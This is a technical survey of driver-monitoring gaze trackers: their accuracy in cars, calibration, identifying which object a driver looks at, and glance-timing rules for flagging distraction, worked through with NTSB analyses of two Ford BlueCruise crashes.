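A network that learns from pictures may learn things that are true only of those pictures. A different camera position changes how a forward look appears, and different lighting changes the shadows around the eyes. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their network on one public collection of images and tested it on others. After training on webcam images of people at laptops, its average error was about 4 degrees on similar images but about 24 degrees on a collection with much larger head turns. When they trained it on the collection with large head turns and tested it on the laptop images, the error was only 7 degrees, so much of the problem is training data that is too narrow.

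Software can remove some of the variation before the network gets the image, usually by warping the picture to look as if the camera were pointing straight at the face and the head were upright. Cheng and colleagues found that this standard correction made their results worse in a car, because the estimate of "upright" became unstable when people turned their heads far. They got better results by pointing the imaginary camera at the face without straightening the head.

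Another remedy is more varied training data. Measuring gaze is slow, so researchers also render artificial eyes, adapt a network using unlabeled images from the new setting, or train on pictures of people whose gaze nobody measured, an approach called weak supervision. *FlexGaze* (2026) covers all three.

Data about other people can't show where a particular driver's fovea is, however. Two people's eyes could look identical to the camera while they looked at points several degrees apart. Lindén and colleagues therefore built calibration into the training. Their network received three adjustable numbers for each eye of each person and learned how to use them. For a new person, the software left the network unchanged and adjusted only those six numbers until the estimates matched a few known points the person had looked at. On infrared images, this cut the error by more than half. An earlier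 system had refitted its whole final stage for each person, and with only four calibration points its results got worse, probably because it had too many values to set from too little data.

### Calibration that the driver doesn't notice

Drivers are unlikely to stare at nine calibration dots every time they get into a car, though a laptop user may put up with it. A driver monitoring system therefore needs either to work without personal calibration or to calibrate itself while the person drives.

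Liu and colleagues describe several ways to work out where a person is looking. In one, the software adjusts each eye's values until the two lines of sight meet, because both eyes normally look at the same point. In another, it predicts which parts of a scene are likely to attract attention and matches the estimated gaze to them over many glances.

Cars offer a third option, because drivers repeatedly look at the same few places. Yuan and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues review, built a system that learned a driver's pattern of glances at the road ahead, the mirrors, the speedometer and the center of the dashboard, and used those glances as calibration points. For example, if the estimates for the driver's most common gaze direction are centered three degrees to the left of the road ahead, the software can shift all its estimates three degrees to the right.

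This calibration assumes that the driver is mostly looking at the road, which is what an attention check is meant to test. If a driver spends the first ten minutes of a trip looking at a phone just below the windshield, the system could, in principle, mistake the phone's position for the road. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting how far the correction can move, or by calibrating only when the driver is steering by hand, since steering through traffic requires looking ahead most of the time.

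### Frames, delay and confidence

Each image gives a separate estimate, which can vary from frame to frame even when the eyes are still. Many systems smooth the estimates with a Kalman filter. For every new frame, the filter predicts the next value from recent movement, compares it with the new measurement, and calculates a value between the two, closer to whichever is less uncertain. One system described in *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) used such a filter to track the pupil, then used the offset between pupil and glint to assign the driver's gaze to one of nine zones.

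Smoothing adds a delay. If software averages the last half second of estimates, a driver who looks up from a phone has to look steadily at the road for half a second before the average fully reflects the change. The San Antonio driver's looks at the road lasted no more than 0.4 seconds, so the average would not have fully reflected any of them.

A low frame rate can also make short looks hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues recorded drivers at ten frames per second and kept five frames from each second, which is enough for training a network. But at that rate, a 0.4-second look appears in about two frames, and a blink could make one of them unusable. Processing each frame further delays any warning.

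Some frames don't support any good estimate because the driver is blinking, has a hand in front of their face or has turned too far away. A tracker can mark these cases by attaching a confidence score to each estimate. Sharma and colleagues use a related method inside their network, which switches off the input for iris position when it finds neither iris and relies on the rest of the eye region, the face and the road scene. The network can then still produce an estimate, but it probably reflects the position of the head more than that of the eyes, and a system that issues warnings needs to account for that. The system also needs a rule for what to do when confidence stays low, since it could otherwise keep warning an attentive driver in dark sunglasses or fail to warn an inattentive one.

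### Naming the object

A driver looking at the "windshield" zone could be looking at the truck ahead, the pedestrian at the curb or the sky. In *Estimating Driver Field of View in Active Safety Systems*, Ji, Lausch and colleagues (2026) note that current distraction warnings check whether drivers keep their eyes on the road, but not what they are looking at. Their system, one of several from 2026 that add a road-facing camera, estimates which region of the road scene the driver is viewing. They trained it in a simulator, where 16 people looked at targets on a screen.

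Cao and colleagues' software identifies the object a driver is looking at. It first estimates the driver's gaze direction and head pose from the driver camera. A formula fitted to the individual driver turns these into a point on the image from the road camera. A neural network divides the road image into labeled pieces, such as an individual car or person, the road surface or the sky. The software then has to select the piece the driver was looking at. Taking the piece under the point doesn't work well, because a distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels wide, and a small error in the gaze estimate then moves the point onto the road or the building behind.

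Their software therefore scores every nearby piece by its distance from the point and multiplies the score by a weight for its type. A person has a weight of 1.5, a car 1.4, the road 1.0 and the sky 0.5, because drivers look at people and cars more than their size in the image would suggest. The weights have more effect when several pieces have similar scores. Suppose distance alone gives the road a score of 55 and a pedestrian 45. These scores are close, so the weights apply almost in full, the pedestrian's score rises to about 67, and the software reports that the driver looked at the pedestrian.

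This is a reasonable guess about an average driver, but it is risky for an attention check because, in doubtful cases, it counts drivers as having seen the things they most need to see. If a driver looks just past a pedestrian, the system may record that the driver looked at her.

In the laboratory, where the software had each person's calibration and people looked at highlighted objects on a screen, it identified the right object 96 percent of the time. On recordings from real roads, it was right for 80 percent of looks at cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights overall, but for only 47 percent of looks at traffic lights alone. Even this required fitting the formula to 30 percent of the frames in each recording, using true gaze points from eye-tracking glasses that an ordinary driver wouldn't be wearing. The software was also wrong for 14 percent of looks at the road itself, and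 any that it assigned to a car or a pedestrian were falsely recorded as looks at that object. Drivers look at the road so much that these errors came to almost 7,000 frames, nearly as many as the 7,535 in which they were looking at one of the other objects.

Sharma and colleagues tried to identify the object a driver was looking at without first estimating a gaze point, since any error in that point carries over to the choice of object. They recorded 35 professional drivers in dense traffic in Kanpur, India, and used eye-tracking glasses to establish where the drivers were actually looking. Their network receives an image of the driver's face and a list of up to 19 objects on the road, each described by its position and size, plus one entry for the background. It compares the face with every entry and picks the best match. On three drivers it had not trained on, it was right 60 percent of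 the time, compared with 51 percent for a method that estimated a point first. It also mistook looks at the background for looks at an object less often (12 percent compared with 23), which is the more useful gain for an attention check.

Even a perfectly accurate gaze point can leave it unclear which object a person is looking at. In *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles*, Deng, Yang and Bian (2026) placed 1,355 points by hand on objects in street images and tested how well different kinds of software could name the object at each point. Software that first cut out the shape under the point often failed because it selected a part, such as a wheel, instead of the whole car. An ordinary object detector and a large model that handles both images and text both did well. The large model was better at small objects such as traffic lights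 at night, but the detector was faster, which matters because a warning about a missed pedestrian is only useful if it comes within a second or two.

An attention check that could reliably identify which object a driver is looking at could warn a driver who hasn't looked at a pedestrian and stay silent for one who has. It still couldn't fully assess whether a driver meets the standard of minimum required attention, because drivers also need to check empty side roads, where these systems have no object to identify.

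## How accurate gaze tracking is outside the laboratory

Software that identifies which gaze zone or object a person is looking at starts from an estimate of where the eyes are pointing, and an error in that estimate can make it identify the wrong one. Good laboratory trackers are accurate to about half a degree. In a car, the error can be several degrees, and sometimes the tracker has no reading at all. How much this matters depends on which gaze targets the attention check has to distinguish.

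### Accuracy, precision and availability

Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, define three measures of a tracker's quality. Accuracy is how close the reported gaze is to where the person is really looking. Researchers measure it by asking someone to look at a known point and calculating the angle between the reported direction g and the true direction t, both written as arrows of length one:

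angular error = arccos(g · t)

Precision is how closely repeated readings agree while the eye stays still. One way to express it is the standard deviation of the readings around their average. The third measure is data loss, the share of expected readings that the tracker fails to deliver:

data loss = 1 − valid readings / (duration × frame rate)

Availability is the share of time with a valid reading. A camera running at 30 frames per second should deliver 1,800 readings a minute, so if 1,620 are valid, availability is 90 percent. It can't reach 100 percent because people blink up to about 20 times a minute, for 150 to 400 milliseconds each. Niehorster and colleagues put the loss from blinking alone at up to about 10 percent.

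An eye tracker can be precise but inaccurate. In *From Laboratory to Road* (Engel and Flohr, 2026), one driver wore eye-tracking glasses and looked at the corners of a checkerboard two meters away. The readings for a given corner typically varied by about 0.3 degrees, but they were off by just over 4 degrees on average. On the road, the same driver named a vehicle aloud and looked at its license plate in each of 41 scenes, and the average error was 4.58 degrees.

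Most of this error was a steady offset that came from wearing the glasses. Engel and Flohr estimated the offset from indoor recordings and subtracted it from the road data, which cut the average error to 1.10 degrees and improved accuracy in every scene. But the offset changed between sessions, so a correction can go out of date.

The accuracy of the glasses also matters for driver cameras, because Cao and colleagues, like Sharma and Chakraborty, judged their software against readings from such glasses. Niehorster and colleagues quote the manufacturer's accuracy figures for two models as 1.8 and 4.6 degrees. If the glasses are off by a few degrees, some of the error that researchers attribute to a driver camera comes from the glasses, and a network trained on their readings may learn the same offset.

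### What an average leaves out

Researchers usually report accuracy as an average, which can hide the errors that matter most. A tracker that is 2 degrees off in 95 frames out of 100 and 40 degrees off in the other five has the same average error as one that is 3.9 degrees off in every frame. The first would sometimes record a look at the road as a look at the middle of the center screen, or the reverse, but the second hardly ever would.

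Errors also tend to grow toward the sides, where a distracted driver may well be looking. *Driving with Central Visual Field Loss II* used a two-camera tracker in a driving simulator, and the tracker's manufacturer claimed an accuracy of 0.5 degrees. The researchers measured errors of 0.86 degrees at the center of the screen and 4.7 degrees at a point 35 degrees to the side, and they based their main tests only on data from within 15 degrees of the center. A carmaker can't exclude the sides, because the mirrors and the car's center display are there. A simulator with four cameras had smaller errors, 1.2 degrees on the central screen and 2.1 degrees at the periphery, according to *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*. *Analyzing Gaze During Driving* maps accuracy at different gaze angles for each participant instead of giving a single figure.

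An average error may also cover only the images that the software could process, which makes a system that often fails look more accurate than it is. *FlexGaze* compares public gaze estimators on eight collections of images, including Gaze360, which shows people indoors and outdoors, some facing away from the camera. Face detectors worked on 88 percent of the Gaze360 test images, and on those the larger FlexGaze model had an average error of about 11 degrees. On the other 12 percent, its average error was about 20 degrees, and all but one of the rival systems could give no estimate because they need to detect a face first.

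Average data loss can also hide large differences between recordings. In *The Tobii Pro Spectrum*, laboratory trackers used with inexperienced participants lost between 0.6 and 4.5 percent of readings on average. In the setup that lost 4.5 percent, the standard deviation was 18.9 percentage points, so a few recordings must have lost a large share of their readings while most lost very little.

The difficulty of the test also matters. In *FlexGaze*, ignoring the image and always guessing the average gaze direction gives an error of 51 degrees on Gaze360 but only 7.8 degrees on GazeCapture, where people mostly look at a phone or tablet in front of them. An error of 7 degrees would be excellent on Gaze360 but barely better than that guess on GazeCapture. *CapStARE* (2025), which reports unusually low errors for a network tested on collections it was not trained on, also warns about comparing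 results across collections.

The table below gives average errors, except for the production car figure, which is a maximum from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| Tracker | Conditions | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, EyeLink | Inexperienced participants looking at a screen | 0.35° to 0.39° | *The Tobii Pro Spectrum* |
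| Laboratory, Tobii Spectrum | Same | 0.47° to 0.71° | *The Tobii Pro Spectrum* |
| Simulator, two cameras | Center of screen; 35° to the side | 0.86°; 4.7° | *Driving with Central Visual Field Loss II* |
| Simulator, four cameras | After 12-point calibration: central screen; periphery | 1.2°; 2.1° | *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* |
| Eye-tracking glasses | One driver on the road: uncorrected; corrected for offset | 4.58°; 1.10° | Engel and Flohr |
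| Driver camera in a Ford Mach-E | Maximum error | 4.1° | NTSB |
| Neural network | Trained and tested on the same collection, three collections | 4.06° to 10.52° | Cao and colleagues |
| Neural network | Trained on one collection, tested on another | 6.93° to 24.15° | Cao and colleagues |
| Neural network | Trained on four collections, tested on a fifth | 5.10° to 17.74° | *FlexGaze* |
| Neural network | Trained on one collection, tested on two others | 2.65°; 9.06° | *CapStARE* |
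| Neural network with personal calibration | Nine people in a simulator | 0.38° | Cao and colleagues |

Results can differ widely even on what looks like the same test. *CapStARE* and Cao and colleagues both trained models on the ETH-XGaze collection and tested them on the same two others. The errors were 2.65 and 9.06 degrees in *CapStARE*, but 6.93 and 15.64 degrees in Cao and colleagues' tests. Extra training can also reduce error for some people and increase it for others. *FlexGaze* trained its larger model on four collections and tested it on ETH-XGaze. The training cut the error by 5.3 degrees for people looking roughly toward the camera but raised it by 6.5 degrees for everyone else.

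Personal calibration gave by far the best result for a neural network. Cao and colleagues asked each person to look at 25 points on a screen a meter away, then fitted a correction for that person. Ninety-five percent of the errors were below 0.74 degrees, and the largest was 1.45 degrees. But they calibrated and tested each person in the same sitting, on the same screen. It is harder to track a driver who adjusts the seat or wears different glasses the next morning.

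Studies on real roads often measure error as the distance between the estimated and true gaze points in an image of the road. Sharma and Chakraborty's software missed by 96 pixels on average, or 6.55 percent of the image's diagonal. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) reports that an earlier system, DGAZE, missed by 187 pixels on a larger image, which works out to about 8.5 percent of the diagonal. Converting these figures to degrees would require knowing how wide a view each road camera had.

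### What an error of 4.1 degrees can separate

NTSB investigators used the Ford camera's maximum error of 4.1 degrees to plan a test of its gaze zones. The driver's eyes were about 36 inches from the lower border of the windshield zone, so the largest error at that distance was:

36 inches × tan 4.1° ≈ 2.6 inches

The same angle covers much more ground further away. On a road 50 meters ahead, it comes to:

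50 meters × tan 4.1° ≈ 3.6 meters

A gaze tracker with an error of 2.6 inches can usually distinguish a look at the windshield from a look at the center screen. Only looks near the border between two zones are in doubt. A screen 30 degrees to the driver's right and 20 degrees down is about 35 degrees from straight ahead, more than eight times the maximum error.

An error of 3.6 meters is roughly a lane's width, so the same camera can't reliably show which of two distant cars a driver is looking at. Two cars side by side in neighboring lanes, 50 meters ahead, are only about 4 degrees apart. A pedestrian half a meter wide at that distance covers little more than half a degree. Even the 1.10-degree error that Engel and Flohr reached after correction comes to about a meter at 50 meters. That is usually accurate enough to distinguish the two cars, but not to distinguish a pedestrian from a parked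 car beside them.

Gaze trackers distinguish the windshield from the center screen less reliably than the geometry suggests, because a maximum error holds only under the conditions in which it was established. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on pictures taken in varied conditions, and it still chose the wrong zone almost one time in five. Cao and colleagues found errors of 15 and 24 degrees on some unfamiliar datasets, and errors that large could shift the estimated gaze from the center screen most of the way to the windshield. A carmaker can avoid much of this error by training on images from its own camera in its own cabin.

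### When two things lie in the same direction

More accurate gaze tracking might not have helped in the second of the two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died.

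The Ford had warned its driver 26 seconds before the crash, after she looked away from the road for a long time. For the last five seconds before the crash, its driver monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the windshield. A picture from two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright and facing forward with both eyes open, but she did not brake or steer.

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the system could have been wrong about what she was looking at. At a Ford facility, they put a driver of similar height in a parked car of the same model and used Ford's equipment to display the gaze zone the system assigned. The driver looked at markers just inside and just outside the windshield zone, far enough from the border to allow for the 4.1-degree error. The system classified 11 of these 12 looks correctly and switched back and forth between two zones on the other, which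 required a large head movement. But when he looked at an object in his line of sight to the road, the system recorded a look at the road.

In the Philadelphia crash, the system had probably estimated the direction of the driver's gaze well enough, but it had no information about how far away she was looking, and its camera couldn't see what was blocking the view. No rule about time spent looking away would have flagged her in the last five seconds before the crash, because the system recorded no looks away in that time. In the San Antonio crash a week earlier, the system had registered the driver's looks away and could have responded to them under a stricter rule.

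The NTSB concluded that this limitation would have let the driver use her phone without a warning. It considered phone use likely, but it also found that she was impaired by substance use. An impaired driver who is looking at the road may also fail to react to a stopped car, and the gaze record is the same as for a driver whose phone use the system misses.

A tracker could in principle estimate how far away a person is looking from the angle between their two lines of sight. Eyes 63 mm apart turn inward by a total of about 7 degrees to look at something half a meter away, and by almost nothing to look at a car down the road. The tracker would have to measure each eye separately, and errors of 4 degrees in each could hide the difference. Software could instead try to detect the nearby object. The NTSB has asked Ford to make the systems in its new vehicles distinguish looks at the road from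 looks at objects in front of it, and left the method to Ford.

### Glasses, light and covered faces

Sharma and Chakraborty list sunglass reflections, sun glare and poor light among the difficulties of filming real drivers, and note that simulators mostly lack them. Ordinary glasses can also interfere by reflecting light over the eye. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review of systems that detect sleepy drivers, cites seven studies that reported lower accuracy for people wearing glasses. Only 47 percent of the studies that relied on the driver's face or behavior reported including anyone with glasses.

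Cheng and colleagues were more careful and lent glasses to people who didn't wear them. But only a few of their participants wore sunglasses, which many drivers put on whenever the sun is out. Some dark lenses let near-infrared light through and others block it, so a driver camera may work with one pair of sunglasses and fail with another.

Changes in light affect the size of the pupil as well as the camera's image. When the pupil widens or narrows, its measured center can shift even though the eye hasn't turned, and many trackers then report a change of gaze. Niehorster and colleagues cite research arguing that this sets a basic limit on the accuracy of current video trackers. In Engel and Flohr's tests, raising and lowering the brightness while the driver looked at a fixed point increased the scatter of the readings by 40 to 50 percent. Driving in and out of the shade of trees produces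 similar changes in brightness.

A mask hides the nose and mouth but leaves the eyes visible, so a system that relies mostly on the eyes should lose less accuracy than one that needs the whole face. When the face is too hidden or turned away for detectors to find, the 20-degree error in *FlexGaze* is a rough guide to the accuracy that remains. That is enough to detect that someone is facing the back seat, but far too imprecise to distinguish a glance at the windshield from one at a mirror.

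Sometimes a tracker stops detecting the head and returns no gaze reading. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* is about filling such gaps by forecasting where the driver is looking. This is risky for an attention check, because a forecast can't show that the driver actually looked there.

These gaps are unlikely to be random. The tracker may lose a driver who reaches into the back seat or bends toward the floor, which is when an attention check is most needed. A system that tracks the driver 95 percent of the time could therefore miss much more than 5 percent of distraction.

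### Differences between people

Gaze estimators also work better for some people than for others. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* examined five existing neural estimators and found severe differences in performance across ethnic groups and between men and women. Researchers had paid little attention to these differences, partly because the public datasets they used recorded where people were looking but not their ethnicity or gender.

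A dataset can cover a narrow group of people. Sharma and Chakraborty's 35 drivers were all men. Cheng and colleagues photographed 85 men and 40 women, all aged 20 to 50, so their results can't show how well the software would work for a 70-year-old driver, whose upper eyelids may cover part of the pupil.

The clearest numbers come from older work on detecting drowsiness, which uses the same kind of face images as gaze tracking. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) tested models trained on public datasets on a more representative set of people, including people with dark skin. Models trained on two of the datasets were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on another dataset seemed to do well overall, but the average hid systematic failures on certain groups. These were research models from 2019, so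 the figures don't describe the cameras in today's cars, but they show how badly a system can do on people it wasn't trained on.

A tracker can also be equally accurate for two groups of people but lose more data from one of them. In *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control*, a laboratory tracker was accurate to about 0.6 degrees both for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and for other children, but the amount of lost data differed significantly between the groups. Some of that difference may come from behavior, such as one group blinking or looking away more. When a driver monitoring system is missing a reading, the cause may likewise be either the tracker or the driver's behavior.

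In *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a 2022 report for the European Commission, Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues found little systematic research on how valid and reliable driver distraction warning systems were. They couldn't propose an official test that would cover a wide enough variety of people. Instead, they recommended that manufacturers supply evidence covering a representative part of the European population and that authorities spot-check basic functions. Euro NCAP has its own requirements on driver variety.

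### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even a detector that is usually right can give mostly false warnings, because attentive moments far outnumber distracted ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver is distracted 1 percent of the time. The detector flags 95 percent of distracted moments (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of attentive ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 moments:

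- The driver is distracted in 100, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- The driver is attentive in 9,900, and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of them, or 495.

If each flag produces a warning, the driver gets 590 warnings, of which 95 are right. That is about 16 percent.

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how often the driver looks away. Uber's operator in Tempe looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and about 91 percent of the same detector's warnings would be correct for a driver like her. A careful driver would get mostly false warnings and might reasonably conclude that the system doesn't work.

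Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of the careful driver's warnings that are correct to only 17 percent. Raising specificity to 99 percent instead would bring that share to 49 percent, and 99.9 percent specificity would bring it to about 91 percent.

A system can also wait for several inattentive readings in a row before it warns. If its errors were independent from one moment to the next, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of attentive moments would flag three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. Waiting therefore works well against random scatter in the readings, but badly against a steady offset or a reflection that stays on the driver's glasses, because those errors last.

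The same overall specificity can also mean very different experiences for drivers. A specificity of 95 percent could mean that the detector wrongly flags every attentive driver 5 percent of the time, or that it flags one attentive driver in twenty all the time and never flags the rest. In the first case, waiting a few seconds before issuing a warning would spare most drivers false alarms. In the second, one driver in twenty would still keep getting warnings while looking at the road.

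## How glances are turned into a verdict of attentive or distracted

A gaze tracker lists the zones a driver looks at, such as the windshield, center screen and mirror, with times. To turn that list into a verdict, designers have to decide which zones count as watching the road, how glances away add up, what cancels them, and what total makes a driver distracted. Different choices can produce different verdicts on the same few seconds of driving. The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio is a good test case because the car recorded both where its driver was looking and how its software rated him.

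### The last seconds in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the center screen to a charging station. The NTSB found that the road was straight and lit, and that the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver, at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

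Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it wouldn't slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving, because the car might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit, and the driver may not have known how much the car depended on him. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect such a system to react to a stationary vehicle at that speed at night.

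The driver monitoring system saved five readings per second for the last five seconds. The driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for the final 0.2. The NTSB's report gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds in its factual section and as one second in its analysis. The glances at the road add up to one second, so the lower figure is probably the length of the longest one.

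The alerts are the only record of the time before that. The system chimed 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time because the driver had looked away continuously for at least five seconds.

### The single-glance timer

Ford set the limit for its single-glance timer at five seconds. A look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds, or a single reading, reset the timer to zero. Ford required a longer look after some alerts, such as one for looking at the floor, but that exception didn't apply in San Antonio.

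In the last five seconds, the timer reached 1.4 seconds, then 1.6, then 1.0. The software's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high. Even lowering the limit to two seconds would not have been enough to trigger an alert, unless the first look at the screen began well before the recording did.

The reset is the weaker part of the rule, because a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would never get a warning, despite looking away from the road for 96 percent of the trip.

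Laboratory work cited by the NTSB suggests how long a look at the road must last to be useful. In a 2019 study by Wolfe and others, people watched short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. To spot hazards with 80 percent accuracy, younger people needed about 0.25 seconds and older people about 0.45, both longer than Ford's 0.2 seconds. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1 percent of the scenes, people given only a brief view missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards. A stopped car on a quiet highway is closer to these rare hazards than to the frequent ones in the 2019 study.

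If Ford had required a full second of looking at the road to reset the clock, none of the driver's three glances at the road would have reset it. Even so, a clock that started with the recording would have reached five seconds only at the moment of impact.

### Where the limits come from

The most common figure in this field is two seconds, which NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-vehicle devices use as the longest acceptable single look away from the road. The evidence comes largely from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers use in-car cameras to record people's ordinary trips. According to Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), looks of more than two seconds at something unrelated to driving double the risk of a crash. Long looks at the rear-view mirrors seem to carry less risk and may even help prevent crashes, though there is less research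 on them. Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring technology, so it has an interest in these numbers.

The doubled risk is an average over many kinds of road, and the risk from any one glance is still small. Drivers who take long looks away may also crash more for other reasons. Risk does not change abruptly at two seconds. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB describes, drivers steering by hand sometimes faced a hazard just as they looked back at the road, with about 2.5 seconds left before a collision. After looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took two seconds to respond and collided more often. The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen lasted between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds, which is in the range where that study found performance getting worse but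 within NHTSA's guideline.

Euro NCAP's limit for a single look is more lenient. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires a car to classify the driver as distracted after a look away of three to four seconds, and the carmaker chooses the exact figure. If the driver is looking at something unrelated to driving, the car should then warn at once, with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. A three-second limit would also have missed the San Antonio driver's last glances, but it would have caught the long look before them sooner. If the chime eight seconds before impact came after five seconds of looking away, it would have sounded two seconds earlier under a three-second limit.

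Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2023) noted that a dangerous situation can develop in less than three seconds. It therefore called for an additional response, in which the car can make its collision warning more sensitive within one second of any continuous look away, without telling the driver. The 2026 protocol requires the warning or automatic braking to come at least 0.2 seconds earlier for an inattentive driver than for an attentive one. After short looks away, the car may return to normal only once the driver has watched the road for at least one second.

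This approach tolerates mistakes well, because a driver wrongly judged distracted will usually notice nothing. The San Antonio driver's looks at the road were too short to switch the extra sensitivity off, so it would have stayed on until impact. At 75 mph, triggering 0.2 seconds earlier gains about seven meters. But the Mach-E's emergency braking never identified the Honda as a hazard, so an earlier trigger would not have helped.

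### Adding up short looks

Euro NCAP's cumulative rule, which sets a limit of ten seconds in 30, targets drivers who repeatedly take short glances at a screen or phone. Euro NCAP calls this pattern visual attention time sharing.

The rule's reset has become less definite. The 2023 protocol gave two seconds of looking at the road as an example of a suitable requirement, and a carmaker that wanted something different had to provide compelling evidence that it was safe. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), which the NTSB cites, requires only that the driver look at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully, and the 2026 version keeps that wording. Both also accept alternative strategies. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver follows the carmaker's declared strategy and keeps each look at the road shorter than the carmaker's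 own reset time. The test therefore checks whether the car does what the carmaker says it does, and leaves the choice of a sensible reset time to the review of the carmaker's documents.

Whether the ten-second rule would have caught the San Antonio driver depends almost entirely on the reset. The NTSB's estimate of 14 to 20 seconds adds the four seconds in the final record to two earlier looks of five to eight seconds each. However, the first of those looks led to an alert 29 seconds before impact, so most of it happened before the 30-second window began. The recorded looks inside the window total 10 to 13 seconds.

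Without a reset, the two long looks would have brought the total to ten seconds by the second chime, eight seconds before impact, which is no earlier than the warning from Ford's timer. With a two-second reset, the driver could have cleared the count by watching the road for two seconds after the chime. The count would then have reached only four or five seconds when he hit the Honda, too few to trigger another warning. If he never looked at the road for that long after the chime, the count might have triggered a warning during the last few glances, or might have fallen just short of the threshold. The saved data don't show which of these happened.

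A driver could also exploit the reset by looking away three times for 2.9 seconds and once for 1.2, with 0.2 seconds on the road between looks, then watching the road for two seconds and starting again. If a brief look at the road ends each glance, this driver stays under both the three-second and the ten-second limits while looking away 79 percent of the time. Few people would drive like this on purpose, but a driver reading messages might come close to this pattern.

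Other designs combine the two kinds of limit in one score. NHTSA describes a method by Donmez, Boyle and Lee that estimates distraction from the length of the current glance and the total length of glances, so a moderately long glance counts for more if it follows several others.

### The share of gaze on the road ahead

Trent Victor's percent road center counts looks at the road instead of looks away:

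percent road center = gaze readings near the road center / all gaze readings × 100

*Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, by Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, gives the most detailed comparison of this measure with a rival. It defines the road center as a circle with a radius of 8 degrees around the direction in which the driver looked most often, recalculated for each trip. Victor's warning system used a radius of 10 degrees and issued a visual distraction warning when the share of gaze on the road center over one minute fell below 58 percent. Unlike the other rules described here, it also treated looking at the road too much, above 92 percent, as a bad sign, because people absorbed in a conversation or a mental task tend to stare straight ahead.

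A one-minute window reacts slowly. If a driver who normally scores 75 percent stops looking at the road altogether, the score takes almost 14 seconds to fall below 58 percent. Victor therefore combined the measure with a limit on single glances.

To fall below 58 percent, the San Antonio driver would have had to look away for more than 25 of the last 60 seconds. The looks that the car recorded could total as little as 14 seconds, so the verdict depends on what he did between them. A shorter window is much more conclusive. He looked at the road center for at most 25 percent of the last four seconds, even counting every look at the windshield. Attentive drivers averaged about 70 percent in the study by Kircher and colleagues, which also used a four-second window. But a window that short would also flag any driver who checks a mirror and then the speedometer, so it would need a different limit.

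The limits don't transfer easily between settings. Kircher and colleagues cite averages of 70 to 80 percent for ordinary driving on real roads but more than 90 percent in one simulator study, so a driver in that simulator could come close to Victor's 92 percent limit just by driving normally.

### A buffer that drains and refills

AttenD, the algorithm that Kircher and colleagues compared with percent road center, uses a single number to account for both long glances away from the road and repeated short ones. This number is a time buffer of at most two seconds, which drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. When the buffer reaches zero, AttenD classifies the driver as distracted.

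Four details make the buffer behave more like attention than a plain timer would:

- Refilling starts only after the driver has looked at the road for 0.1 seconds, to allow for the time the eyes and mind need to adjust.
- Looks at the mirrors or speedometer are free for the first second, and the buffer drains only after that.
- The road zone covers whatever the driver can see through the windows within a circle 90 degrees across, excluding the mirrors.
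- The car warns only above 50 km/h, and not while the driver is signaling a turn, braking or steering sharply.

The table shows the results of applying AttenD and simpler counts to the San Antonio record, assuming that AttenD's buffer was full at the start and refills as fast as it drains. All figures are in seconds, and the last three columns show the state at the end of each glance.

| Time before impact | Gaze | Ford's timer | Total time looking away | AttenD buffer |
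|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0 (empty at 2.3) |
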